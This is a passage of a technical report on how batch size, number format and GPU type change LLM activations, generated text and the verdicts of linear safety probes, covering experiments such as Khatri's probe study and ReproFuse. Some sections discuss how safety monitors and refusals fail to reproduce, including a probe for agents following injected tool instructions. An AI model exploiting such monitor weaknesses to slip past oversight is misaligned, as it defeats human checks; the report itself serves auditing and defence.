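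The three types of probe were a linear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units, and a small neural network with three such layers. Khatri trained one probe for every combination of model, task, number format, layer, position and type, always on activations from batches of 4. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 864 probes, or 768 without Gemma's fp16 runs.

Khatri then compared each probe's accuracy in its own configuration with its accuracy in the others, which gave 5,568 differences. In a separate analysis of individual verdicts, Khatri applied each final-layer probe trained on fp32 activations to activations from two runs on the same text. The runs in each of the 174 pairs differed in batch size, number format or both. With three types of probe, this gave 488,070 comparisons at each position.

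### Probes that read the prompt

Changing the batch size moved prompt activations by about 1% in bf16 and about an eighth of that in fp16. In fp32, at least 99.9% of the prompt activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B stayed bitwise identical, while Gemma-3-4B's changed in their last few digits. Gemma ran on a different GPU from the other two, so Khatri couldn't tell whether the model or the hardware caused the difference.

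Increasing the batch size from 4 to 16 changed the activations about as much as increasing it from 4 to 8 or from 8 to 16. This is because each batch size effectively produces a new random set of rounding errors. If larger batches shifted the activations steadily in one direction, the changes from the two smaller steps would add up.

This helps to explain an odd result for Gemma-3-4B, where changing the batch size moved the activations slightly more than changing the number format. Two bf16 runs with different batch sizes differed by 0.49%, while a bf16 run and an fp32 run differed by 0.44%. The fp32 run is very close to the exact answer, so its distance from a bf16 run is roughly the bf16 run's rounding error. Two bf16 runs each have an error of that size. If the errors were completely independent, the runs would differ by √2, or about 1.4, times either error. The measured ratio of 1.1 suggests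 that the two runs share part of their error. Khatri found the same pattern in the two larger models, but the fp32 runs for those models used a different GPU, so only Gemma gives a clean comparison.

Errors also grew little through the layers, with deeper layers typically only 1.6 times as noisy as the third. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) contains a similar measurement on TinyLlama-1.1B, a much smaller model. The difference between that model's bf16 and fp16 activations began at 0.39% of their length and stayed below 1.3% in all 22 layers.

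Noise of this size barely affected the probes' accuracy. At the prompt, 74% of the changes in configuration left a probe's accuracy exactly the same, and the largest of the 1,392 differences was 0.47 percentage points, or five film reviews out of 1,066. Accuracy rose about as often as it fell. Monitors that classify an activation by its nearest neighbours among stored examples might do worse, because changing the batch size in bf16 altered those neighbourhoods more noticeably. The overlap between an activation's ten nearest neighbours in the two runs was 0.95, where 1 would mean that they were all the same.

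The density of scores at the threshold should be much the same in every format, so the flip-rate formula predicts a flip rate proportional to the noise. Changing the batch size flipped 0.143% of prompt verdicts in bf16 and 0.018% in fp16. The ratio of these rates is 7.9, close to the noise ratio of about 8.

That agreement is weaker than it looks. The fp16 rate comes from about 6 flips in 33,660 comparisons. Even if the flips were independent, that count would be compatible with a true ratio from about 4 to 22. The bf16 figure also includes Gemma, whose activations moved only about half as much as those of the other two models, so the formula actually predicts a ratio closer to 6.

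A comparison based on more flips, about 250 in total, also fits. Averaged over the three models, changing the batch size in bf16 moved the activations 1.2 times as much as switching between fp32 and bf16, and it flipped 1.2 times as many verdicts (0.143% against 0.117%). Both percentages cover the same models and texts.

Independent evidence comes from a study of fairness audits, *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026), which used Qwen3-4B-Instruct to classify 204,204 records about income, employment, mortgage lending and hospital readmission. Each record's score was the difference between the logits of two label words. Because a logit is a weighted sum of the model's final activation, this score is in effect a linear probe whose weights come from the model's output layer. Replacing a 64-bit reference computation with bf16, which also switched the attention kernel, changed 586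 decisions, or 0.29%. That rate is the same order of magnitude as Khatri's 0.117%, which came from different data.

The flip rate in Zhang and Chu's study ranged from 0.016% for employment to 0.67% for readmission, even though the model and number formats were the same. The thresholds help explain the difference. The readmission threshold selected about 10% of patients, while the employment threshold was so far into the tail that hardly anyone scored near it. A flip rate measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another unless the density of scores at the threshold is similar.

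### From a rounding error to a different text

At the prompt, the probe reads the same text in both runs. Once the model starts writing, this is no longer guaranteed.

Suppose the prompt is "a slow but rewarding film", and the model's top two candidates for the next word are "with" and "about", with logits of 20.125 and 20. In bf16, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so "with" leads by the smallest possible amount, and a rounding error of one step can remove that lead. One run continues "with a fine cast", while the other continues "about nothing much". Each chosen word is fed back in as input, so the two runs process different text from then on. A sentiment probe that reads a few words later may well correctly classify one as positive and the other as negative.

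Khatri had saved the logits at the four positions but not the generated tokens. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, so the saved logits were enough to tell whether two runs had chosen different tokens at each position. In bf16, changing the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of texts and the 20th for 25%. In fp16 the figures were 0.4% and 3.6%, and in fp32 no token differed at any of the four positions.

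The first generated token and the probe's verdict depend on the same prompt activation, so they can be compared directly. The token changed about 15 times as often as the verdict. This is because two good candidates among the roughly 100,000 possible tokens often have nearly equal scores, while most examples are far from the binary probe's single threshold.

Other experiments confirm that near-ties are responsible. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compares 32,640 token choices made by Qwen2.5-0.5B in fp16 when sequences were run alone with the same choices when they were run in a batch of 32. Batching changed 62 of the choices. In all 62, the top token had led by less than 0.05 logits, although only 4.3% of all choices were that close. Running the sequences alone a second time changed nothing, which rules out random variation between runs.

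The margins were similarly small in *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), a study of *speculative decoding*, in which the large model checks several drafted tokens in one pass instead of writing them one at a time. This changes how the additions are grouped. At the 296 points where the text first diverged, the top token led by a median of 0.125 logits, compared with 3.12 over all positions. In 39% of these cases, the two best tokens had the same bf16 logit. When the token changed, the replacement was a close runner-up. *MarginGate* (2026) tested chat versions of Llama and Qwen at different batch sizes and found that the original token always remained in the top three.

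*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* reports that switching TinyLlama between bf16 and fp16 changed none of 100 first tokens. This doesn't really conflict with Khatri's flip rate of 2.85% for the same switch. At that rate, 100 prompts would produce about three flips on average, and about one sample in 18 would contain none. The paper attributes its result to the switch moving each logit by only about 0.026, while the top token led by 0.70 on average. But a large average lead doesn't rule out flips, because they come from the few prompts with a very small lead.

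Small risks at each token add up over a longer text. If 25.8% of texts have diverged by token 20, the average risk is about 1.5% per token, because 0.985²⁰ is about 0.74. For fp16, 3.7% of texts have diverged, which gives 0.19% per token. The ratio between the two per-token rates is again close to 8, but this time the fp16 figure is based on about 400 diverged texts rather than 6 flips.

At 1.5% per token, half of all texts would diverge within about 46 tokens. That is much faster than in the tests of LLM-42, where Llama-3.1-8B's outputs typically matched for a few hundred tokens. The task may explain the difference, because a film review without chat formatting can continue in many ways, which probably makes near-ties more common than in an answer to a question. The figure of 25% diverging by token 20 may therefore not apply to chat replies.

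### Verdicts on generated text

The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed between two runs, by where the probe read and what differed between the runs. The last two columns split the token 20 result by whether the generated text matched at all four logged positions.

| What differed | Texts that diverged | Prompt | Token 5 | Token 10 | Token 20 | Token 20, matching text | Token 20, diverged text |
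|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in fp32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Batch size, in fp16 | 3.7 | 0.018 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 15.8 |
| Batch size, in bf16 | 25.8 | 0.143 | 1.12 | 2.18 | 3.63 | 0.28 | 13.2 |
| fp32 or fp16 | 5.2 | 0.012 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 13.3 |
| fp32 or bf16 | 32.6 | 0.117 | 1.38 | 2.69 | 4.37 | 0.24 | 12.9 |
| bf16 or fp16 | 30.9 | 0.102 | 1.34 | 2.35 | 4.05 | 0.26 | 12.5 |
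| All pairs | 20.6 | 0.076 | 0.87 | 1.64 | 2.76 | 0.15 | 12.9 |

The overall rate at token 20 is the average of the rates for diverged and matching text, weighted by how common each was:

0.206 × 12.9% + 0.794 × 0.15% ≈ 2.7% + 0.1% = 2.8%

About 96% of the verdict flips occurred where the text had changed. Once the text had changed, the verdict flipped at similar rates, 12.5% to 15.8%, whether the operator had changed the batch size or the number format. The formats differ mainly in how often they produce a different text.

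Over all pairs, the flip rate for diverged text was 3.75% at token 5, 7.5% at token 10 and 12.9% at token 20. Most of this increase is probably due to when the texts diverged, rather than to the probe having more trouble as they drift apart. Khatri counted a text as diverged throughout if it differed at any of the four logged positions, but only 33% of these texts had diverged by token 5. The others were still identical when the probe read them at that point. If those flipped at the usual low rate for matching text, the texts that had already diverged must have flipped about 11% of the time, not far below the figure for token 20.

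When texts diverged, the probes were classifying different text, but it was no harder to classify. Their accuracy on diverged texts was within about 0.2 percentage points of their accuracy on matching texts, with no consistent direction.

Matching texts still flipped about twice as often at generated positions as at the prompt, 0.12% to 0.15% compared with 0.076%. Some of these texts may not have fully matched, because Khatri's method would miss a difference at token 7 if the two runs produced the same word again by token 10. The probes' accuracy on matching texts also fell from 94.6% at the prompt to 87.7% at token 20, so more examples were probably close to the threshold later in the text.

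Khatri suggests three options for anyone who runs a probe on generated text. They can use batch-invariant kernels, so that the model writes the same text every time. They can run the finished text through the model again in a fixed configuration and score that. Or they can accept the flips and measure how often they occur on their own server. The second option also helps an auditor who has a copy of the original reply, because reusing that reply instead of generating a new one removes the changes in text that caused 96% of the flips.

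### Why accuracy misses most of the changes

Accuracy moved by an average of only 0.31 percentage points at token 20, because most of the changed verdicts cancelled out. An invented example with similar proportions shows how. A probe classifies 1,000 messages in two runs:

| | Second run right | Second run wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run right | 860 | 15 | 875 |
| First run wrong | 12 | 113 | 125 |
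| Total | 872 | 128 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 87.5% to 87.2%, a difference of three messages. But 27 messages got a different verdict, 15 that were right the first time and 12 that were wrong. An auditor needs to know about all 27, because the change in accuracy reflects only the difference between the 15 and the 12.

In Khatri's data, nearly equal numbers of verdicts changed in each direction. At token 20, 6,671 changed from "no" to "yes" and 6,813 from "yes" to "no". A monitor with this pattern gains about as many false alarms as it loses detections. The number of changed verdicts was about twice the change in accuracy at the prompt and nine times the change at token 20.

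Khatri also reports *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects the agreement between two runs for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the runs always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. It was 0.999 at the prompt and 0.941 at token 20, where the observed agreement was 97.24%, so chance agreement there must have been about 53%.

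Correcting for chance matters more when a monitor rarely raises an alarm, as is normal for a safety probe on ordinary traffic. In Zhang and Chu's employment task, the model selected only about 71 of 75,763 people. Switching to bf16 changed 12 decisions, so the two runs agreed on 99.98% of people. But 12 changes are a lot relative to 71 positive decisions, and kappa would be about 0.92. For a rare alarm, the most informative figure is the share of flagged examples that the second run flags again, which can't be determined from the overall flip rate.

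Another common measure, *AUROC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. In Khatri's experiment it changed by at most 0.05 percentage points, even at token 20. The probes therefore ranked the examples about equally well in every configuration. But AUROC doesn't use a threshold, so it doesn't measure how many examples crossed one.

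A probe with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe meant to predict whether an AI agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with the threshold set to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe action.

Khatri also measured the share of positives that the probes caught at a 1% false-alarm rate, which changed by at most 0.34 percentage points. This measure is closer to how people use safety probes. However, it is usually computed with a new threshold for each run, chosen to keep the false-alarm rate at 1%, while a deployed monitor keeps its old threshold.

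### No flips in 201,960 comparisons

Khatri found no flips in 201,960 comparisons when the model ran in fp32 and only the batch size changed. If these were independent trials, the true flip rate would almost certainly be below one in 67,000.

The verdict comparisons aren't independent, because they come from only 1,870 texts. Each text appears 108 times, once for each combination of three models, three probe types, four positions and three pairs of batch sizes. The three probe types read the same activation. The pairs of batch sizes also overlap. If the verdict at batch size 4 matches the verdicts at 8 and 16, those two must match each other. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, nearly all the prompt activations were bitwise identical across batch sizes, so the probes received the same input in those cases.

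Counting texts is safer. If a share p of all texts would produce a flip somewhere in their 108 comparisons, the chance of drawing n texts without finding one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,870, this falls to 5% when p is 0.16%. So the experiment shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in 620 similar texts would produce a flip. Gao applies the same formula to setting alarm thresholds. To claim with 95% confidence that a threshold keeps false alarms below 5%, one needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, and repeated attempts at the same case don't count.

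The flip-rate formula gives a better reason to expect very few flips in fp32. Even at generated positions, changing the batch size typically moved fp32 activations by 0.00007% of their length, about 14,000 times less than in bf16. The expected number of flips in 201,960 comparisons is therefore about 0.02. The same argument applies to the choice of tokens, which explains why the text never diverged.

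Khatri concludes that fp32 is exactly reproducible across batch sizes for auditing purposes, at least in this experiment. This is true of the verdicts and the logged tokens, but not of every bit of the activations. Some bits changed in Gemma-3-4B even at the prompt, and in the other two models in nearly all cases at generated positions. An auditor who compared hashes of the activations would report a mismatch even though the verdict had not changed.

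### How far the results carry

The probes classified spam and film reviews, which have clear labels, rather than harmful content. Real safety probes work on harder material. In an earlier paper, Khatri and colleagues reported that their harm probe reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 99% on direct requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, but only 83% and 84% on two other safety datasets, BeaverTails and AEGIS 2.0. They didn't test numerical stability. Harder tasks usually leave more examples near the threshold, and in the 2026 experiment the accuracy of probes on generated text changed almost twice as much for film reviews as for spam.

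Another reason Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive is that operators set their thresholds to give few false alarms. Whether this is right depends on the measure. Few examples score near a threshold far out in the tail, so the share of all traffic that flips may be lower than in Khatri's tests, but the share of *alarms* that flip may be higher, as in the employment task. An operator who mainly cares about server load can use the first measure, but a user who wants to know whether a block would be repeated on another machine needs the second.

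The rates also describe a single reading of a single text. Many monitors read a conversation or an agent's work at several points and raise an alarm if any score is too high. Gao shows that with ten independent readings, a 5% false-alarm rate per reading becomes 40% for the whole task. Flips don't add up in quite the same way, because a flip at one point doesn't change the outcome if another score is already well above the threshold. Still, Khatri's figures don't directly give the flip rate for a whole conversation.

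The closest test on safety data measured refusals, not probes. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, gave harmful requests and other test questions to three small chat models (1 to 3 billion parameters) at different batch sizes. An automatic scorer found a changed label in 0.51% of the safety cases. Kadadekar read 63 of the changed replies and found a real change in behaviour in only 17. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as when the model refused both times in different words. This lowered the estimate to about 0.16%, based on one person's judgement.

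That figure is close to Khatri's 0.14% for prompt probes in bf16, but the resemblance is probably a coincidence, because Kadadekar's models ran in fp16 and the label describes a whole reply. In a larger set of 15 models, the rate of changed labels ranged from zero to 2.39%. Models whose wording changed more often also tended to change their safety labels more often, with a correlation of 0.91, which fits Khatri's finding that flips follow changes in the text. Of 55 prompts that had changed label before, 22 did so again in ordinary vLLM and none did in its batch-invariant mode.

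Kadadekar's results give less support to the idea that flips are always evenly split between the two directions. Across the 15 models, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. In a separate test that varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of 31 flips went in the unsafe direction. The counts are small, and the main direction differs between the two tests. An operator should count flips in each direction on their own model before relying on the symmetry that Khatri found.

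Khatri also tested only batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16. Production servers may handle hundreds of requests of different lengths at once, often with chunked prompts and cached prefixes, and Khatri tested none of these conditions. Larger batches wouldn't necessarily add more noise in bf16, since going from 4 to 16 was no worse than going from 4 to 8. But the exact match in fp32 may not hold at a batch size of 256, because it depends on the GPU using kernels with the same reduction order at every batch size. The results also cover only dense models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, not the much larger mixture-of-experts models that many companies run.

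Each probe had just one training run. Khatri repeated all the accuracy tests with the same random seed and got exactly the same results, which rules out chance variation in the training code. But a different seed would have produced slightly different probes, and it isn't known how much their accuracy would have varied. If retraining typically moved accuracy by a point, a shift of 0.47 points from batching would hardly matter in comparison.

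Khatri is the preprint's only author, and nobody appears to have replicated it. The closest earlier result also comes from Khatri, who published *Do All LLMs Know When They're Being Harmful?*, a study of safety probes across model families, with Dun Li Chan in August 2026. According to Khatri, that study found that batch size left prompt activations largely unchanged, but it didn't cover generated text.

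The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the hardware, because no pair of runs differed only in the GPU. Most runs used an NVIDIA L4, but the two larger models didn't fit on it in fp32, so Khatri ran them in fp32 on an A100. For these models, every comparison between fp32 and a 16-bit format therefore also changes the GPU. This change is unlikely to have caused the main results, since leaving those comparisons out doesn't alter the conclusions. The flip rate at the prompt was 0.088% for pairs that shared a GPU, compared with 0.076% overall.

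## The same model on different GPUs

When an operator replaces A100 GPUs with H100s, the model's activations will change even if the weights, software and batch size stay the same. An auditor faces the same problem when the type of GPU that produced an old score is no longer available. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues measured the effect on generated text in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, a preprint from September 2026. They ran three models in bf16 on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 31% to 100% of the answers had different text on at least two of the GPUs.

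Some of the difference comes from the software, which picks different kernels and settings for different chips. The rest comes from the chips themselves, because the units that do most of the arithmetic don't add numbers the same way in every generation.

### Kernels and settings that depend on the chip

NVIDIA's cuBLAS library has many kernels for the same operation and chooses among them by GPU type and matrix shape. In *cublasSdot_v2() gives different results when running on different GPU types*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, Icey describes computing an fp32 dot product with the same program on two types of GPU. The results differed by about 0.000015 or 0.00003. The smaller difference is exactly the gap between adjacent fp32 values for a result between 128 and 256. Someone replied that kernels written for a particular architecture usually add in a different order.

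The number of multiprocessors on a GPU can also change the order of additions. The A100 used in Cooper and colleagues' tests has 108, the L40S has 142 and the H100 has 114. A kernel that splits long dot products to keep every multiprocessor busy will split them differently on each GPU. For one matrix in an 8-billion-parameter model, a common rule for choosing the split gave 2 parts on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100. This is why NVIDIA guarantees reproducible cuBLAS results only across GPUs with the same number of multiprocessors.

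An *autotuner* times many versions of a kernel on the local GPU and keeps the fastest, so the settings depend on the individual machine. Cooper and colleagues gave an autotuner the same 72 candidates on each of three GPUs, and it chose the same one on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. When they repeated the search on the A100, the autotuner chose a different candidate for one shape, because two were almost equally fast. A server that runs its autotuner at every start could therefore return different scores after a restart.

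Most of these choices did not affect the output. For a given input, the 72 candidates for generation produced only 4 distinct outputs, because the settings changed the reduction order almost entirely through the number of parts in the split. With everything else fixed, the choices made on each GPU gave identical results on 7 of the 9 shapes.

### What tensor cores do differently

An A100 and an H100 can produce different results even with the same kernel and settings. Most of a model's multiplications run on *tensor cores*, the matrix units of NVIDIA's GPUs. The standard for floating-point arithmetic specifies the result of every ordinary addition, but tensor cores don't follow it in the 16-bit formats, and NVIDIA doesn't document what they do instead.

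Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, fed the GPUs numbers chosen to reveal particular details of the rounding and built a software model of that behavior. They compared the model with the real chip on large sets of random inputs and corrected it until every bit matched.

A tensor core takes several products at once, together with the running total. It lines them up with the largest of them, cuts off all binary digits beyond a fixed place, adds what is left, and shortens the sum to fp32. An ordinary fp32 unit adds one number at a time and rounds each result to the nearest value. The group size and the number of digits depend on the generation:

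| GPU | 16-bit products added at once | Binary places kept |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 |
| A100, A30, A2, L40S | 8 | 24 |
| H100, H200, B200 | 16 | 25 |

Suppose the first product is 1 and the next four are 2⁻²⁵ each. The exact sum is 1 + 2⁻²³, the next fp32 number after 1. The H100 keeps 25 binary places and returns it, but the A100 keeps only 24, so it drops all four small products and returns 1.

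The number of products a GPU adds at once can have the same effect. If the first product is 1, the second and ninth are 2⁻²⁴, and the rest are 0, the H100 adds them all at once and gets 1 + 2⁻²³. The A100 adds the first eight and truncates 1 + 2⁻²⁴ to 1, then adds the ninth and truncates the sum to 1 again.

The result can even depend on which factors were multiplied to get a product. On the V100, Khattak and Mikaitis added two products of 2⁻²³ to 2.25. The chip kept the small products when 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5 but dropped them when it came from 1 × 2.25, because it lined up the digits differently.

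*An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) used a different method, modeling three tensor-core generations in formal logic, and reached compatible conclusions. It also found that the cores cut digits off instead of rounding, and its preliminary tests suggested that the H100's generation keeps more digits.

Upgrading from an H100 to a B200 leaves the 16-bit tensor-core arithmetic unchanged, although the software may still run a different kernel. The 8-bit arithmetic changes from 13 binary places in the H100's native 8-bit units to 25 in the B200's. Software models of tensor-core arithmetic, such as the reconstruction of the A100 generation's tensor cores in *Hawkeye* (2026), make it possible to emulate one GPU on another machine.

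### When fp32 is really TF32

*TF32* is a mode that NVIDIA introduced with the A100 generation to speed up fp32 matrix multiplication. The numbers stay in memory as fp32, but the tensor cores use only 8 exponent bits, as in fp32, and 11 significant bits, as in fp16. PyTorch warns that multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix, which should leave it unchanged, can give a different matrix in this mode. For example, an entry of 1.0001 would become 1, because the next TF32 value above 1 is about 1.001.

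A program can therefore run in TF32 while labelling all its data fp32, depending on the GPU and the software version. PyTorch added TF32 in version 1.7 and made it the default for matrix multiplication on A100-generation GPUs, according to *PyTorch and TensorFloat32*, a post on its developer forum. Version 1.12 turned it off by default, according to *Precision and Accelerating*, part of the documentation for the medical-imaging toolkit MONAI. From version 1.7 through 1.11, the same script would have computed in TF32 on an A100 but in real fp32 on a V100, whose tensor cores accept only fp16.

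Turning TF32 off in PyTorch isn't always enough. Triton, the language of many vLLM and SGLang kernels, has its own precision setting, which defaults to TF32 on recent GPUs. Cooper and colleagues turned TF32 off in PyTorch but didn't set Triton's precision in their kernels. The results matched TF32 bit for bit on all nine shapes and all three GPUs. Their error reached 0.076% of the output's scale, about 160 times the error of real fp32.

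These results also support Khattak and Mikaitis's finding that the A100 and the L40S have the same tensor-core arithmetic. In TF32, the results from those two GPUs matched on all nine shapes, and the H100's results differed from both on all nine.

TF32 is popular because it is fast. Real fp32 took 2.4 times as long for typical generation shapes and 5.6 times as long for typical prompt shapes. Anyone comparing two "fp32" scores needs to know whether TF32 was enabled for each.

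### Twelve configurations and LayerCast

Yuan and colleagues tested how much the serving configuration affects benchmark results. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined the GPU type (L40S or A100), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The largest effect was on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems. In bf16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes long chains of reasoning, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points.

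Yuan and colleagues summarise this as up to 9% variation, which makes it sound smaller than it was. That figure is a standard deviation, the typical distance from the average. For 12 results to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst must be at least 17.5 points apart. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the gap was at least six problems, or 20 points. The standard deviation fell to 5.74 points in fp16 and to zero in fp32. On another maths benchmark, MATH500, more than 90% of this model's answers diverged in bf16, compared with 2.2% in fp32.

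The 9.15 points can't be attributed entirely to the type of GPU, because the batch size and the number of GPUs also changed. Yuan and colleagues directly compared the two types only on how much the top token's probability varied within each. It varied slightly more on the A100, but that doesn't show how far an A100's result is from an L40S's.

Running everything in fp32 would avoid most of the variation, but it doubles the memory and the time. Yuan and colleagues' alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights of the linear layers (the matrix multiplications outside attention) in bf16 and converts each matrix to fp32 just before using it. This conversion is exact, because a bf16 number is an fp32 number whose last 16 bits are zero. Rounding activations to 16 bits enlarges small differences, and LayerCast avoids this by doing all the computation in fp32. It used 34% less memory than full fp32,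 and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

LayerCast has two weaknesses. It slows generation because the GPU must write and read a full-size fp32 copy of each weight matrix on every pass, and reading weights takes most of the generation time. It also uses cuBLAS for the multiplication, and cuBLAS still selects different kernels on different GPUs.

### Fixing every addition in advance

ReproFuse, the system that Cooper and colleagues built, keeps LayerCast's number formats but replaces its multiplication kernels. The new kernels read the weights as bf16 and widen them inside the GPU's registers, so no fp32 copy has to pass through memory. They follow four rules:

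1. They use only standard fp32 arithmetic, on the GPU's ordinary units. Each step is a *fused multiply-add*, which computes a × b + c with a single rounding, and the standard fixes every bit of its result.
2. They don't autotune. One setting applies to matrices with up to 64 rows and another to larger ones, and both are the same on every GPU.
3. They split long dot products into a number of parts that depends only on the length, then add the subtotals in a fixed order. With atomic additions instead, 50 runs on one GPU gave 50 different results in 15 of 18 tests.
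4. Up to 64 rows, they are batch-invariant.

Another way to get the same sum on different GPUs is to group the numbers by exponent before adding them. NVIDIA's CUB library has a setting that does this and guarantees identical results across GPUs. It uses a fixed number of exponent ranges, three by default.

Cooper and colleagues first tested single multiplications with identical inputs. ReproFuse's results matched in every bit across the A100, L40S and H100 on all seven test cases. LayerCast's results differed between the A100 and L40S on all seven. LayerCast's multiplications ran on ordinary fp32 units, where each operation gives the same result on any chip, so the differences must come from the reduction order alone.

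They then gave four maths and science benchmarks to three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with greedy decoding and a batch size of 32, after fixing a date in one model's prompts that would otherwise have changed overnight. That made 12 combinations of model and benchmark:

| | bf16 | LayerCast | ReproFuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with different text on at least two GPUs | 31–100% | 0–0.51% | 0–0.08% |
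| Combinations with any difference | 12 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Average position of the first different token | 65–208 | 187–3,551 | 671 |

Two of the combinations separate the effect of the GPU from that of the batch especially clearly. On AIME'24, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B each produced the same text every time they were run in bf16 on the same GPU, but their text differed between GPUs on every problem.

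ReproFuse's 0.08% represents a single school-maths problem. The top two candidates for one token had exactly equal logits on the H100, while on the other two GPUs one of them led by 0.0000038. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to attention in the model's first layer, which ReproFuse doesn't replace. The input to that step was identical on all three GPUs, but the H100's output differed by about 0.00000006. The model's final answer stayed the same.

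The H100 almost always produced the same text as the A100 and L40S, but its logits rarely matched theirs exactly. Under ReproFuse, the gap between the top two logits was bitwise identical at 98.4% of positions between the A100 and L40S, but at only 9.6% between either of them and the H100. An auditor who required identical bits would still reject most results moved to or from an H100, until someone also fixes the order of operations inside attention.

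ReproFuse was faster than LayerCast in all 36 tests, by a factor of 1.17 to 1.43 on the A100 and H100 and 1.6 to 3.1 on the L40S. Not using tensor cores changes which GPU is the best buy. The L40S can do 91.6 trillion ordinary fp32 operations per second, compared with 51.2 trillion for the H100. In a test of generation with 32 requests, the L40S, which is cheaper to run, was at least as fast as the H100 on four of five kinds of matrix.

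### Why extra precision never quite reaches zero

LayerCast makes the noise very small, while ReproFuse removes it from the linear layers. To see why this difference matters, Cooper and colleagues compared the margin g, the top token's lead over the runner-up in logits, with Δ, the change in that lead between two GPUs. The chosen token changes only if the lead shrinks by more than g.

Over 2.6 million token choices, about 1% of margins were below 0.1 and about 0.01% were below 0.001. For small x, the share of margins below x is roughly ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. Since half of all changes favour the leader, the chance of a flip at one token is

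p ≈ ½ × ρ × (mean size of Δ)

and the chance that an answer of L tokens diverges somewhere is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. This is the same reasoning as the flip-rate formula for probes, with a tie between two tokens in place of the threshold.

The typical Δ was 0.063 in bf16 and 0.00002 to 0.00004 under LayerCast. With ρ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.06, p is 0.003, and a 300-token answer has a 59% chance of diverging. With Δ = 0.00003, the chance falls to about one in 2,200, but a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens, which raises it to 1.5%. The number of flips falls in proportion to the noise, so only a Δ of exactly zero guarantees the same text.

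The formula is rough because it treats the margin and the noise as independent. Across the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and method that showed any divergence, the predicted rate was typically 1.5 times the measured rate. That is quite close, given that the measured rates ranged from 0.08% to 100%.

### Does fp32 depend on the batch size?

Two findings about fp32 seem to contradict each other. When Khatri changed the batch size on an A100, at least 99.9% of the prompt activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B stayed bitwise identical. Cooper and colleagues also used an A100, but with cuBLAS in fp32, the first row of the result changed at every batch size they tried above one.

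The number of rows probably explains this. Each of the 128 tokens in Khatri's padded prompts takes up one row, so batches of 4, 8 and 16 gave matrices with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 rows. Cooper and colleagues tested 1 to 64 rows, as in generation, where each request contributes one row per step.

Suppose a kernel divides its output matrix into 128 × 128 tiles and the matrix has 4,096 columns. With 512 rows there are 128 tiles, enough to occupy all 108 cores of an A100, and larger batches add more. With 4 rows there are only 32 tiles, so a fast kernel may use split-K.

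Khatri's measurements at generated positions fit this explanation. The matrices there had only 4 to 16 rows, and a median of 0.02% of the same two models' fp32 activations were bitwise identical. But row count doesn't fully explain the differences, because Gemma-3-4B lost bitwise identity even at the prompt, on an L4 GPU with the same padded prompts.

For a probe that reads the prompt, the exact match in fp32 may thus fail on short prompts. A 20-token message processed alone gives a matrix of 20 rows. A long prompt can also give a matrix with few rows if most of it is already in the prefix cache.

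### Chips from other makers

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) compared three NVIDIA GPUs (the A100, RTX A6000 and H200) with Huawei's Ascend 910, which they say nobody had tested in this way before. On each chip they ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters in bf16. They batched ten test questions with other, randomly chosen questions 50 times and recorded how much the probability of each candidate token varied.

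The probabilities varied by almost the same amount on all four chips. They varied most between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 and 1, even though the underlying logits varied about equally across the whole range. A probe's probability behaves the same way.

The four chips may still have disagreed with one another, because Fu and colleagues measured the spread of results on each chip, and two chips can have equally wide spreads around different values. The result suggests that the number format largely determines the size of the noise, whoever made the chip. The effect of batch size is less clear. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones, and Khatri found no trend, but they all measured it differently.

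AMD's equivalent of tensor cores, the *matrix core*, is also undocumented. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) examines three generations, from the MI100 to the MI300. The width of the running total, the rounding and the treatment of very small numbers can differ between vendors, and between generations from the same vendor. According to PyTorch, the 16-bit matrix instructions on AMD's MI200 GPUs replace *denormal* numbers, those too small for the format's full precision, with zero. In fp16 these are numbers below about 0.00006, so an activation of 0.00005 would count as zero on the MI200 but not on the other AMD GPUs that PyTorch supports.

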